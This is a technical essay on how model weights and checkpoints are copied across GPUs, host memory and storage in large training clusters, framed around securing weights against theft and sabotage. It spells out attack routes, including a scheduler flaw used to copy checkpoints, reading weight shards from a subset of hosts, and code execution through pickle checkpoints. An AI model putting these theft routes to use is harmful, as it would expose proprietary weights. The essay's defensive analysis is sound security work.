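# Cluster schedulers, checkpoints and storage: where model weights go during training

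## Model weights, training clusters and the attackers considered

A large language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well, and anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on their own hardware. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, also called parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one disk drive. DeepSeek published its weights, so no one needs to steal them, but several leading companies keep theirs secret.

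Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which RAND thinks the thief might infer from the weights themselves. The owner cannot take back a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

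### One job, from submission to first checkpoint

Companies train models as large as DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster, a large group of computers that work on one problem together. The calculations here assume a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. The GPUs sit in 2,048 servers, or hosts, each with eight GPUs, a CPU, ordinary memory and local disks.

An engineer starts the run from a login machine by submitting a job, a short file that names the training program, the number of hosts and the account under which the program should run. The job goes to the scheduler, the software that divides the cluster among its users. The usual choices are Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which Google first developed to run online services. The scheduler holds the job in a queue until 2,048 hosts are free, then orders each of them to start. On every host, a small background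 program called the scheduler's agent carries out the order, usually with administrator rights. It prepares the software the job needs, connects the host to shared storage and starts the training processes, commonly one per GPU.

The cluster now runs 16,384 processes, all copies of the same program. They connect over the network and divide the model among themselves, because it is too large for any single GPU. Each process fills its part of the model, called a shard, with random starting values. In every step, the processes read some training text from storage, compute the error in the model's predictions, exchange results over a fast network that links the GPUs, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

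After some number of steps, the training program saves its progress in a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. Typically, each process copies its shard from GPU memory to the host's ordinary memory, then writes it to a file on a local disk or on storage shared by the whole cluster. The checkpoint is complete once every process has finished writing its file. If a host later breaks down, the scheduler restarts the job and the processes load the checkpoint instead of starting again from random values.

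The first save also gives a thief another way to take the weights. Before it, the weights exist only in pieces across the GPUs. The save writes a second complete set to files, which anyone with read access can copy. Even if there are thousands of files on many machines, together they hold all the weights in plaintext (readable form). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of how well existing security standards fit AI training, describes checkpoints both as the means of recovery for a long run and as "a portable copy of the model". It finds that the standards cover access to checkpoints poorly.

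### Direct and indirect access

A component of the cluster has direct access to the weights if readable weights pass through it. In the run above, these components include the GPUs, the training program and every library it loads, and the operating system on each host. The network cards, switches and storage servers that handle shards also have direct access, unless the shards were encrypted earlier.

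A component has indirect access if it never handles weights but can start code on machines that do, or issue credentials for those machines. Examples are the scheduler, the system that issues user accounts, and the server from which hosts fetch their software.

Both kinds belong to the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software whose failure or compromise could expose the weights. These components are called "trusted" because the owner must rely on them, whether or not anyone has found them trustworthy.

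An attacker who exploits the scheduler may be able to steal model weights even though the scheduler never reads them. Suppose the storage servers release checkpoints only to the training account. An attacker who finds a flaw in the scheduler could use it to start an extra job under that account, on a single host, and run a ten-line program that copies out the first checkpoint of the run. The storage servers would send the files because the account is authorized to read them. Ordinary disk encryption would not prevent this, since the storage system decrypts whatever an authorized account requests.

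Intruders have got in through software of this kind before. RAND lists flaws in Ray, a framework that spreads AI work over many machines, that could let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency. It also notes that hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, left their Kubernetes administration consoles open to the internet without a password. The broader concern is the control plane, the software that controls which job runs where and with what permissions. The Foundation for American Innovation also counts firmware management and the small controllers that switch servers on and off remotely as part of the control plane, and warns that a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster.

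Encryption can take a component with direct access to the weights out of the trusted computing base. For example, a storage server that receives only encrypted files, and never the key, cannot leak readable weights. Encryption protects much less against a component that can start a program on the machine where the key is in use, so that kind of access needs a different remedy.

### RAND's five security levels

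How much of this matters depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
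| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The 1,000 specialists assumed at SL5 include spies and burglars as well as programmers, and their skills are years ahead of anything public. They also have access that their state has built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications. RAND expects even the strongest states to carry out only a handful of such operations.

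The strongest states also have zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so no update protects against them. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND study put the median time before an outsider finds the same flaw at five years. The strongest states differ from other attackers in how many they have. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence might contain an attacker with two zero-days, but RAND warns that an attacker with fifty can break through both the layers and the monitoring. RAND therefore sets benchmarks of two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

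RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability." In a training cluster, any program with access to the weights may have a flaw that such an attacker already knows about. Prompt updates cannot fix a flaw that the defenders haven't found, but removing the program's access to the weights closes that route.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed about thirty people from government, AI companies and the security industry, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower four levels. Systems at those levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed"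 to thwart most of its attackers. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

### Few copies, in few places

RAND's advice on copies starts at SL2, well below the level of state attackers. At this level, RAND tells organizations to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. It calls this a prerequisite for many other protections, since nobody can guard a copy they have lost track of. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service. Only about 20 people should be able to make further copies, with approval from several others each time.

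RAND lists extra copies of the weights with weaker protection, such as checkpoints left over from a training run, among the ways attackers can get around good security. Uber lost user data in a similar way when attackers found database backups in a less secure environment.

A thief may also need only part of a copy. Models often work tolerably well with each weight rounded to four bits, so RAND tells defenders to assume that a thief will take only that much. For DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, that is about 336 gigabytes, a quarter of the two-byte size. RAND adds that a portion of the weights, perhaps 25 percent, might give a thief dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parts for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 is such a model. RAND presents the risk from a partial theft only as a possibility, but it is a reason to treat even an incomplete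 set of shards as worth stealing.

RAND counts "training" as one location, but a run of this size writes many checkpoints through several layers of software onto thousands of machines. An organization could fully follow the rule about locations and still not know how many copies of the weights it holds.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research ideas, reprints the attacker classes unchanged and renames the 2024 levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. It treats weights as easier to protect than research ideas because an organization can centralize them. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls for a national effort to make SL5 possible. It argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. It proposes prototypes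 that would at first run finished models but not do pretraining, the long main phase of training.

The most detailed successor comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government and data centre operators. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower, and said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab states its level publicly. The group published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It uses RAND's definition of the SL5 attacker, is meant to make the level attainable by 2028 or 2029, and confines systems with direct access to protected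 weights to isolated network zones called Weight Enclaves. The draft is version 0.1, and the group expects to revise it heavily.

### Theft, tampering and stoppage

An attacker inside a training cluster can steal the model weights, tamper with the run, or stop it. An attacker who copies the weights leaves the run untouched, so the owner may never notice. An attacker could also change the weights, data or code, for example to plant a hidden behaviour that they can trigger later, or halt the run by killing the job or deleting its checkpoints.

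RAND's 2024 study covers only theft and treats the other two as important but separate, while Thiergart and colleagues cover all three. Thiergart had argued in her talk that sabotage becomes more tempting as rivals draw level, because a state with an equally good model has little reason to steal and much to gain from slowing a competitor down. She thought slow, covert sabotage was especially hard to detect. Her point is fair, and a cluster protected against theft may still be vulnerable to sabotage.

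Theft is the main concern here, and tampering and stoppage are covered where a defence against theft affects them, as it often does. Deleting old checkpoints leaves a thief less to find, but it also leaves fewer points from which to resume after a failure or an attack. Encryption involves a similar trade-off. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires keys that nobody can recover by another route. This stops a thief from exploiting the recovery system, but an operator who loses the key to the only checkpoints also loses the run.

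One of the open problems Thiergart listed was what a radically simpler set of training software would look like. For the worked run, this means asking how many copies of the weights the run needs, how many components with direct or indirect access to them it needs, and which of these copies and components its operator can remove, reduce or encrypt.

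## The training state and its copies in GPU memory

The GPUs in a training cluster hold much more than the weights. They also store extra numbers for each weight, called the optimizer state, which help determine how the weight changes in the next step. A checkpoint records the training state, which consists of the weights, the optimizer state and a few small bookkeeping items.

### What the training state contains

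GPUs do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, because short numbers are faster to multiply and move. But each step changes a weight only slightly, and a 16-bit number is often too coarse to record the change. The training program therefore also keeps every weight as a 32-bit (four-byte) number. It applies each change to this master copy, then rounds the result to get the new 16-bit working weight.

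The rule that sets the size of each change is called the optimizer. The most common one, Adam, starts from the gradient *g*, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a particular weight *w*. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight and updates them at each step:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here *m* averages recent gradients and *v* averages their squares. The learning rate η scales every update, β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also applies a small correction in the early steps. Averaging the gradients smooths out noise between batches of text, while dividing by √v reduces the updates to weights whose gradients are large. Training programs usually store both averages as 32-bit numbers, which adds eight bytes per weight.

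Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up these items and arrived at 16 bytes per parameter, including two for the gradient. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, uses the same count and gets 1,120 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. For the 671 billion parameters of the worked run, it gives these totals:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | One set in the worked run |
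|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working weights | 2 | 1.34 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 1.34 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 2.68 TB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 2.68 TB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 2.68 TB |

A checkpoint needs only the last three items, which take up 12 bytes per parameter, or 8.05 TB in total. The program computes new gradients at every step, and it can recreate the working weights by rounding the master copy. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the much smaller bookkeeping items saved with these three: the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data.

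Some programs also save the working weights. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured a checkpoint of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters. It contained 13 GB of 16-bit weights and 82 GB of 32-bit optimizer files. The optimizer files take up close to 12 bytes per parameter, as expected for a master copy and two averages. A checkpoint of this kind would take up 9.4 TB in the worked run.

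Muon, an optimizer used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 (*Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, 2025), needs less memory than Adam. It stores one running average instead of two for the weight matrices inside the model, and developers usually train the remaining weights with a variant of Adam (*MeqMuon*, 2026). Since those matrices contain nearly all the weights, Muon would cut the worked run's saved state to about 5.4 TB. Storing Adam's averages as 8-bit numbers instead would cut them to about a quarter of their size.

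The working weights can also use fewer bits. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most operations when it trained DeepSeek-V3, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA software that can store the working weights in 8 or 4 bits. By default, the software still keeps the master copy and the optimizer state in 32 bits, and it writes low-precision weights to checkpoints as 16-bit numbers. Lower-precision working weights therefore save much more GPU memory than checkpoint space.

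### Which parts the GPUs split and which they duplicate

Engineers can split a model's weights among GPUs in several ways. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers, and the groups process the text in turn. Tensor parallelism cuts individual weight matrices into pieces. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, places different experts on different GPUs.

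Data parallelism duplicates the weights. Each group of GPUs holds a complete set and works on different text, and the groups combine their gradients at every step so that their copies stay identical. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, combining data parallelism with two ways of splitting the weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it cut each matrix into 8 pieces and the layers into 16 stages, so each group of 128 GPUs held a full copy of the weights. At 16,384 GPUs, there were 128 groups.

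If every group also kept its own optimizer state, the cluster would store the same numbers 128 times. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed this duplication with ZeRO, which assigns each GPU a separate slice of the state. At the end of a step, the GPUs add up their gradients and send each slice of the total to the GPU responsible for it. That GPU updates its slice of Adam's averages and the master copy, rounds the new weights to 16 bits and sends them to the other groups.

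Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, calculated how much memory ZeRO would save for DeepSeek-V3 in an example layout they devised with 1,024 GPUs. Without ZeRO, each GPU would need about 82 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. Splitting the optimizer state across GPUs would reduce this to about 40 GB, and splitting the gradients as well would reduce it to 20 GB.

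ZeRO can also split the working weights, which reduced the figure to just under 10 GB. A widely used version of this method is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights, collects the rest of a layer from other GPUs just before it needs them, and discards the borrowed weights afterwards. Mehta shows that splitting the optimizer state adds no network traffic, whereas splitting the weights raises total traffic to 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. Engineers therefore have a reason to keep duplicate working weights even when they store the optimizer state only once.

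### The count for the worked run

If 512 GPUs hold one complete set of working weights, as assumed for the worked run, its 16,384 GPUs hold 32 sets, or about 43 TB. The master copy adds one more complete set, in 32-bit form, spread across the whole cluster. With eight GPUs per host, each set of working weights sits on 64 of the 2,048 hosts, with about 21 GB on each.

DeepSeek's own layout also gives 512 GPUs for a complete set of weights. DeepSeek's *profile data* list 64-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism as the settings for training DeepSeek-V3, and Zhang and Su put the number of pipeline stages at 16, which makes 1,024 GPUs (64 × 16). But DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds text into the pipeline from both ends and therefore stores the weights twice. Each stage holds layers from both the front and the back of the model, so half the stages, or 512 GPUs, contain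 a complete set.

| Layout | GPUs that hold one set | Eight-GPU hosts | Sets on 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 128 | 16 | 128 |
| Worked run (assumed) | 512 | 64 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with DualPipe | 512 | 64 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3, same pipeline without the duplicate | 1,024 | 128 | 16 |

The DeepSeek-V3 rows scale its layout up to the size of the worked run. The Llama 3 row describes the cluster in the middle of a step because, although Meta used FSDP, each GPU kept the weights it had collected until it finished computing the gradients.

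The 43 TB counts each weight once per set, but real layouts also repeat some weights within a set. Expert parallelism divides only the experts, which make up about 97 percent of DeepSeek-V3's weights by Zhang and Su's parameter counts. In DeepSeek's layout, every GPU also stores the other weights of its layers in full, which would more than double the 43 TB. Fan and colleagues split the experts of a two-trillion-parameter model over 512 GPUs and most of its other weights over 64. Their cluster of 12,288 GPUs therefore held 24 copies of the experts and 192 of those other weights. The repeats don't help a thief, because the experts are the part that is hard to collect.

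### What a thief has to read

An attacker must read 64 hosts, one at each position in the layout, to steal the worked run's weights from GPU memory. The 32 hosts at each position hold identical shards. An intruder who took over hosts at random would need about 280 on average to cover every position. A careful intruder would need fewer, because each training process has a record of its own position and of how the program has divided the model.

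Having to compromise 64 hosts is a weaker barrier than it looks, because they all run the same software and a zero-day that works on one will probably work on the others. An attacker who controls the scheduler can also start a program on all of them at once. The spread does help a defender who watches for unusual activity, since the attacker must read memory and send data from 64 hosts unnoticed.

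The thief may not need all 64 hosts, since RAND warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might already be dangerous. In DeepSeek's layout, each pipeline stage covers eight hosts, and each host holds an eighth of the experts in that stage's layers, along with all the other weights of those layers. Two hosts from each of eight suitable stages, 16 in all, would therefore give the thief a quarter of the experts in every layer and all of the model's other weights. It is uncertain whether such a model would work well.

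The thief can leave most of the training state behind, because running the model doesn't require Adam's averages. Maurya and colleagues call the optimizer state essential for restarting training successfully, but a thief could train the model further with fresh averages, as developers commonly do when they adapt a finished model. The 16-bit weights are a sixth of the size of the state that the run saves. If the thief rounds them to four bits, as RAND tells defenders to assume, they shrink to one twenty-fourth of the saved state, or about 5 GB from each of the 64 hosts. The thief can do the rounding on the hosts, before any data leaves the cluster.

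Timing is a minor problem for the thief. The weights change at every step, so shards copied at different steps belong to slightly different models. But Maurya and colleagues point out that the weights stay fixed while the GPUs compute errors and gradients, which takes most of each step, so a program that reads all 64 hosts during the same step gets a consistent set. A mixture of neighbouring steps would probably work too. Meta produced the final Llama 3 by averaging checkpoints from the last part of training, which suggests that weights from nearby steps are compatible.

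When GPUs collect weights on demand, a thief who watches for a whole step needs access to even fewer hosts. In the system of Fan and colleagues, each group of 64 GPUs permanently stores only an eighth of the experts, but collects the rest from other groups during every step. All the weights therefore pass through those 64 GPUs, which sit in 16 four-GPU hosts. The extreme case is FSDP without any other kind of splitting. If eight GPUs train a model of 70 billion parameters this way, each stores 17.5 GB of weights, but the full 140 GB passes through each of them in every step, so a thief on a single GPU could record the whole model.

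### The copies that training needs

Training requires one master copy with its optimizer state, and at least one set of working weights for the GPUs to compute with. The worked run has 31 more sets because it uses data parallelism. Fan and colleagues trained the full DeepSeek-V3, though only in speed tests, on 256 GPUs that together held a single set of the experts.

Some duplicates bring little benefit. *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) showed that rearranging the schedule can remove DualPipe's second copy of the weights "almost for free", and DeepSeek added this version to its published code. A pipeline of the same length then stores the weights only once, so a thief must read twice as many hosts to get them all.

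DeepSeek also kept a running average of the weights in the hosts' ordinary memory and updated it after every step, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used it to estimate early how well the model would perform once the learning rate had fallen. The average is another complete, usable set of weights outside the GPUs, but the training steps do not depend on it. An operator who wants fewer copies could drop it and know less about the model's progress, or compute it only occasionally from saved checkpoints.

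Removing the other working sets is harder to justify. An operator could apply FSDP across the whole cluster, so that 16,384 GPUs permanently stored one set between them, but the GPUs would then exchange far more data over slow links. This would also do little for secrecy, because every GPU would collect each layer in readable form before using it. However engineers arrange the training, each GPU needs part of the model in readable form to compute with it. Protecting those parts depends on who can read GPU memory, which is determined by hardware protection and the software that controls the hosts.

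As GPUs gain memory, a complete set of weights fits on fewer hosts. The whole training state of the worked run, with gradients and working weights, comes to 10.7 TB, which would fill about 135 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, so NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V3* recipe requires 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers. Fan and colleagues used a quarter as many GPUs, each with about 298 GB. Engineers have good reasons to keep the weights on few hosts, since GPUs in the same host or rack exchange data fastest.

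## How a checkpoint is saved and how often

The processes of a training run work in lockstep, so one failed GPU normally sends all of them back to the last checkpoint (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly Meta engineers, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). The way a training program saves that checkpoint determines how many extra readable copies of the weights appear on the hosts, and the interval between saves determines how many appear in storage.

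The main example here is ByteCheckpoint, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs on a platform with tens of thousands of GPUs. Wan and colleagues presented it at NSDI 2025, a conference on networked systems. It builds on Distributed Checkpoint, the saving tool in PyTorch, the library most training programs use.

### One save, step by step

Before any weights move, each process sends a coordinator a list of the names, shapes and positions of the shards it holds. The coordinator removes duplicates and sends back a plan for which process writes each shard. Without this step, a run with 32 identical sets of working weights might write the same numbers 32 times. Earlier tools assigned all the writing to one group of GPUs, and the other GPUs had to wait. ByteCheckpoint assigns each shard to the process with the least to write so far. Planning took 62 seconds for a model with 405 billion parameters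 on 8,960 GPUs, but ByteCheckpoint reuses the plan until the layout changes.

Next, the program needs a consistent snapshot. The simplest method is to pause training until the copy is finished. DataStates-LLM, by Maurya and colleagues, instead copies during the next step, before the GPUs update the weights, and delays the update only if the copy isn't ready. The saved position in the training data also has to match the snapshot. Collecting it can take about eight seconds when four reading processes hold a gigabyte of prepared text, so ByteCheckpoint prepares it one step early. If a GPU fails during the snapshot, the new checkpoint is lost and training restarts from the previous one.

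The training process then copies its part of the state from GPU memory into a buffer in the host's ordinary memory. The buffer is "pinned", meaning that the operating system may not move it, so the GPU can write to it directly. In the worked run, the 8.05 TB of saved state comes to 3.9 GB per host, or about half a gigabyte per GPU. On the test machines of Maurya and colleagues, the link between a GPU and its host could carry 25 GB per second, so copying one GPU's share would take about 0.02 seconds. ByteCheckpoint alternates between two buffers, filling one while it empties the other. Only the training process is handling the weights at this point, but the operating system and any program with administrator rights can read them from host memory with standard tools.

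The weights then leave the training process. Before writing them, the program has to serialize the data, which means turning the objects in memory into a sequence of bytes. ByteCheckpoint starts several helper processes for this, and they put the finished files in shared memory, a part of ordinary memory that behaves like a disk. Other programs differ in who does the work:

- PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), a reference page last updated in July 2026, describes a background save that copies the entire state into CPU memory and then writes it from a separate thread of the training process. Users can choose a separate process instead, and the copy sits in shared memory by default so that such a process can reach it.
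- NVIDIA's *core.dist checkpointing.strategies.filesystem async*, a page on the Megatron training software, describes several writer processes that take over once the data is in CPU memory.
- In NVIDIA's library for recovering from failures, the background process can itself start child processes that write files in parallel.

All of these helpers have direct access to the weights. Files in shared memory remain after the process that created them ends, so if a helper crashes before finishing, its files can stay there until another program deletes them or the host restarts.

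Upload threads on all hosts now send the files to storage at the same time. Each process writes one file for the weights, one for the optimizer state and one for small items, so the worked run would produce 49,152 files per save, plus a few for the position in the data. ByteCheckpoint retries failed uploads and logs the stage at which each failure occurred. Readable shards also pass through the storage client, the program on the host that exchanges data with the storage servers. Because the weights and optimizer state are in separate files, a thief can take the weights and skip the much larger optimizer files.

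A single metadata file describes how the shards fit together. For every piece of every weight matrix, it records the name, the full shape, the position of the piece, the file that holds it and the byte at which it starts. The file contains no weights, but the names and shapes reveal most of the model's architecture, which a thief would otherwise have to work out, so it deserves the same protection as the shards. ByteCheckpoint also sends timing data, including file paths and the current step, to a remote database, which therefore holds partial information about where the checkpoints are stored.

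Finally, the processes confirm that every shard has arrived, because a restart needs all of them. In the standard method, every process waits until the last one has reported. At about 10,000 GPUs, ByteDance's engineers saw this stall training for roughly 20 seconds per save. ByteCheckpoint instead collects the reports in the background through a tree of processes. In NVIDIA's Megatron, the finishing step also runs only after all processes have saved. PyTorch signals the program when the copy in CPU memory is complete and again when the upload is complete. The checkpoint would survive the loss of a host only after the upload is complete.

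If a process fails before the last report, the checkpoint never becomes valid, and training returns to the previous one. The shards that did arrive stay in storage until someone deletes them, which the run doesn't require. An incomplete set is still useful to a thief, since a save that fails after nine tenths of the weight files have arrived leaves nine tenths of the model in readable form.

### What stays in the host's memory

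The buffers can hold weights long after the save ends. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster software company Lablup, describes 523 saves over 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster. The cluster trained Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, in late 2025. Each save wrote about 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, close to the expected 12.

On that cluster, the training software reserved a buffer in shared memory at startup and reused it for every save. Most hosts set aside about 48 GB. Saves came about 2 hours and 13 minutes apart, so a host's shard of the latest checkpoint stayed in shared memory for most of that time, unless the software wiped the buffer, which Lablup doesn't report. When the software wrote the shard to storage, the operating system put another copy in the page cache, where it keeps recently used file contents. Lablup also found signs that a restarted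 session was reading data an earlier session had left in the page cache. Those measurements show that cached files outlast the job that read them, but they can't separate checkpoint data from training text.

For the worked run, a pipeline like ByteCheckpoint's on storage that uses the page cache would leave these copies:

| Location | Software that handles it | Size | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
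| Two pinned buffers | Training process | 3.9 GB per host in each | Later saves, or the end of the process |
| Files in shared memory | Helper processes, upload threads | Up to 3.9 GB per host | Deletion, reuse or a restart of the host |
| Page cache | Operating system | Up to 3.9 GB per host | The system's need for memory |
| Checkpoint files | Storage client and servers | 8.05 TB in total | Deletion |

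Host memory could thus hold up to four sets of the saved state, or about 32 TB across the cluster. These copies are of little use to a thief who can read GPU memory, since the weights are already there on 64 hosts. They are more useful to an attacker who can read files in shared memory but not the memory of the training process.

Maurya and colleagues avoid most of this for speed. DataStates-LLM is written in C++, and its threads run inside the training process, so no helper process receives the weights. It reuses one circular pinned buffer and bypasses the page cache when writing to storage, so the pinned buffer is the only one of the three kinds of copy left in host memory. A program could also overwrite the buffer with zeros after each upload. For 4 GB per host, this takes well under a second and can happen in the background, so an operator has little reason to leave it out.

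### ByteCheckpoint's speed against other tools

Saving speed can be measured by the stall, which is how long the GPUs wait, or by the full duration, which ends when the last shard is in storage. Wan and colleagues compared ByteCheckpoint with PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint on a small video model and with Megatron's own saving tool on a 70-billion-parameter text model. They gave no comparison for the largest run, which had 405 billion parameters and came from actual model development.

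| Model | GPUs | Software | Stall | Full save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, 4 billion | 128 | PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint | 61.4 s | 236 s |
| Video, 4 billion | 128 | ByteCheckpoint | 0.38 s | 23.7 s |
| Text, 70 billion | 4,800 | Megatron | 4.70 s | 76.2 s |
| Text, 70 billion | 4,800 | ByteCheckpoint | 0.36 s | 8.6 s |
| Text, 405 billion | 8,960 | ByteCheckpoint | 0.59 s | 51.1 s |

ByteCheckpoint reports cutting stalls by a factor of 54 on average across four tests. Most of that average comes from the video model on 128 GPUs, where the factor was 161. PyTorch's tool did badly there because it reassembled split matrices across the GPUs, one after another, before saving them. ByteCheckpoint saves the fragments as they are and records their positions. For the text model, which is closer to the worked run, the stall shrank by a factor of 12 to 13.

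Wan and colleagues also ran the baselines themselves, and had to write the code connecting them to ByteDance's storage. The comparison left out the position in the training data, which the other tools could not rearrange for a new number of GPUs. With that included, ByteCheckpoint's save on 4,800 GPUs took 25 seconds instead of 8.6. The absolute figures still show that a stall of under a second is possible on nearly 9,000 GPUs.

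Maurya and colleagues tested on a smaller scale, with up to 256 GPUs and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They report that DataStates-LLM reached three to four times the checkpoint throughput of TorchSnapshot, an earlier PyTorch tool, and cut training time by a factor of up to 2.2. The second figure comes from tests that saved after every step, so saving took up a far larger share of the time than it does in an ordinary run. A breakdown of one process's work on a model with seven billion parameters is more informative. Writing to storage took 16.1 seconds with the default method of DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, 11.5 seconds with TorchSnapshot and 3.8 seconds with DataStates-LLM. DeepSpeed also spent 3.9 seconds on serialization, almost all of it avoidable because a weight matrix is already stored in memory as a plain sequence of bytes.

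### File formats that can run code

The format of a checkpoint file affects security as well as speed. PyTorch's basic save function relies on pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program that the loader runs to rebuild the stored objects. Some objects need custom code to rebuild them, so the file's instructions can import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. An unrestricted loader will call whatever function the file names, including one that runs a command on the machine.

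Anyone who can alter a pickle checkpoint can therefore choose what code runs when a program loads it. In the worked run, an attacker who controls a storage server could replace one file and wait for the next failure, about three hours away on average. When the run restarts, the attacker's code runs inside a training process, with readable weights in memory and network connections to other hosts. This gives the attacker access to the weights even if the storage system never held them in readable form, unless the loading program checks that the file is unchanged.

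Recent versions of PyTorch narrow this route by restricting their loading function, by default, to calling functions on an approved list. But users can turn the restriction off for files that need it, and the loader still interprets instructions from the file, so an attacker with a stock of zero-days may find a way around the list.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, contains no instructions for the loader to execute. A file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type, shape and byte position of each array, followed by the raw numbers. A flaw in the code that reads the header is conceivable, but that code is small and does one simple job. The numbers are not encrypted, and the format has no signature that would reveal a changed weight.

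Training checkpoints are harder to move to safetensors than finished models because they also contain data other than arrays of numbers. PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint loads all of this other data with its general loading function, and Maurya and colleagues allow it to be stored as JSON (a plain text format), pickle or a custom format. ByteCheckpoint can export safetensors files, mainly for compatibility with Hugging Face's tools. An operator who wants no pickle in the restart path would have to store the step number, the random number state and the data position in a plain format such as JSON. These items are few and simple, so the change would take modest work and remove a whole class of attack.

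### The best interval between saves

Each save stalls training, so saving often wastes time, but saving rarely means losing more work when a failure occurs. The standard formula for balancing the two is named after John Young and John Daly. Let T be the time between saves, δ the length of the stall that each save causes, and M the mean time between failures.

The stalls take up a fraction δ/T of the run. Failures strike at random moments, so each one destroys half an interval of work on average. With one failure every M, the fraction lost is T/2 divided by M. The total waste is:

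waste(T) = δ/T + T/(2M)

The waste is smallest where its slope is zero:

−δ/T² + 1/(2M) = 0

T = √(2δM)

At this interval, the two kinds of waste are equal and total √(2δ/M). Restart time adds to the loss, but it doesn't depend on T, so it doesn't change the best interval.

The worked run assumes a stall of 30 seconds. This is roughly what a simple blocking save would cost if storage accepted all 8.05 TB at about 270 GB per second, slightly above the rated maximum of 250 GB per second on Lablup's much smaller cluster. With a failure every 3.1 hours (11,160 seconds), the formula gives:

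T = √(2 × 30 × 11,160) ≈ 818 seconds, or about 14 minutes

Stalls and lost work then each take up 3.7 percent of the run. If the run lasted 54 days, as Llama 3's main training phase did, the program would save about 5,700 times and write 46 PB (46,000 TB), an average of about 10 GB per second.

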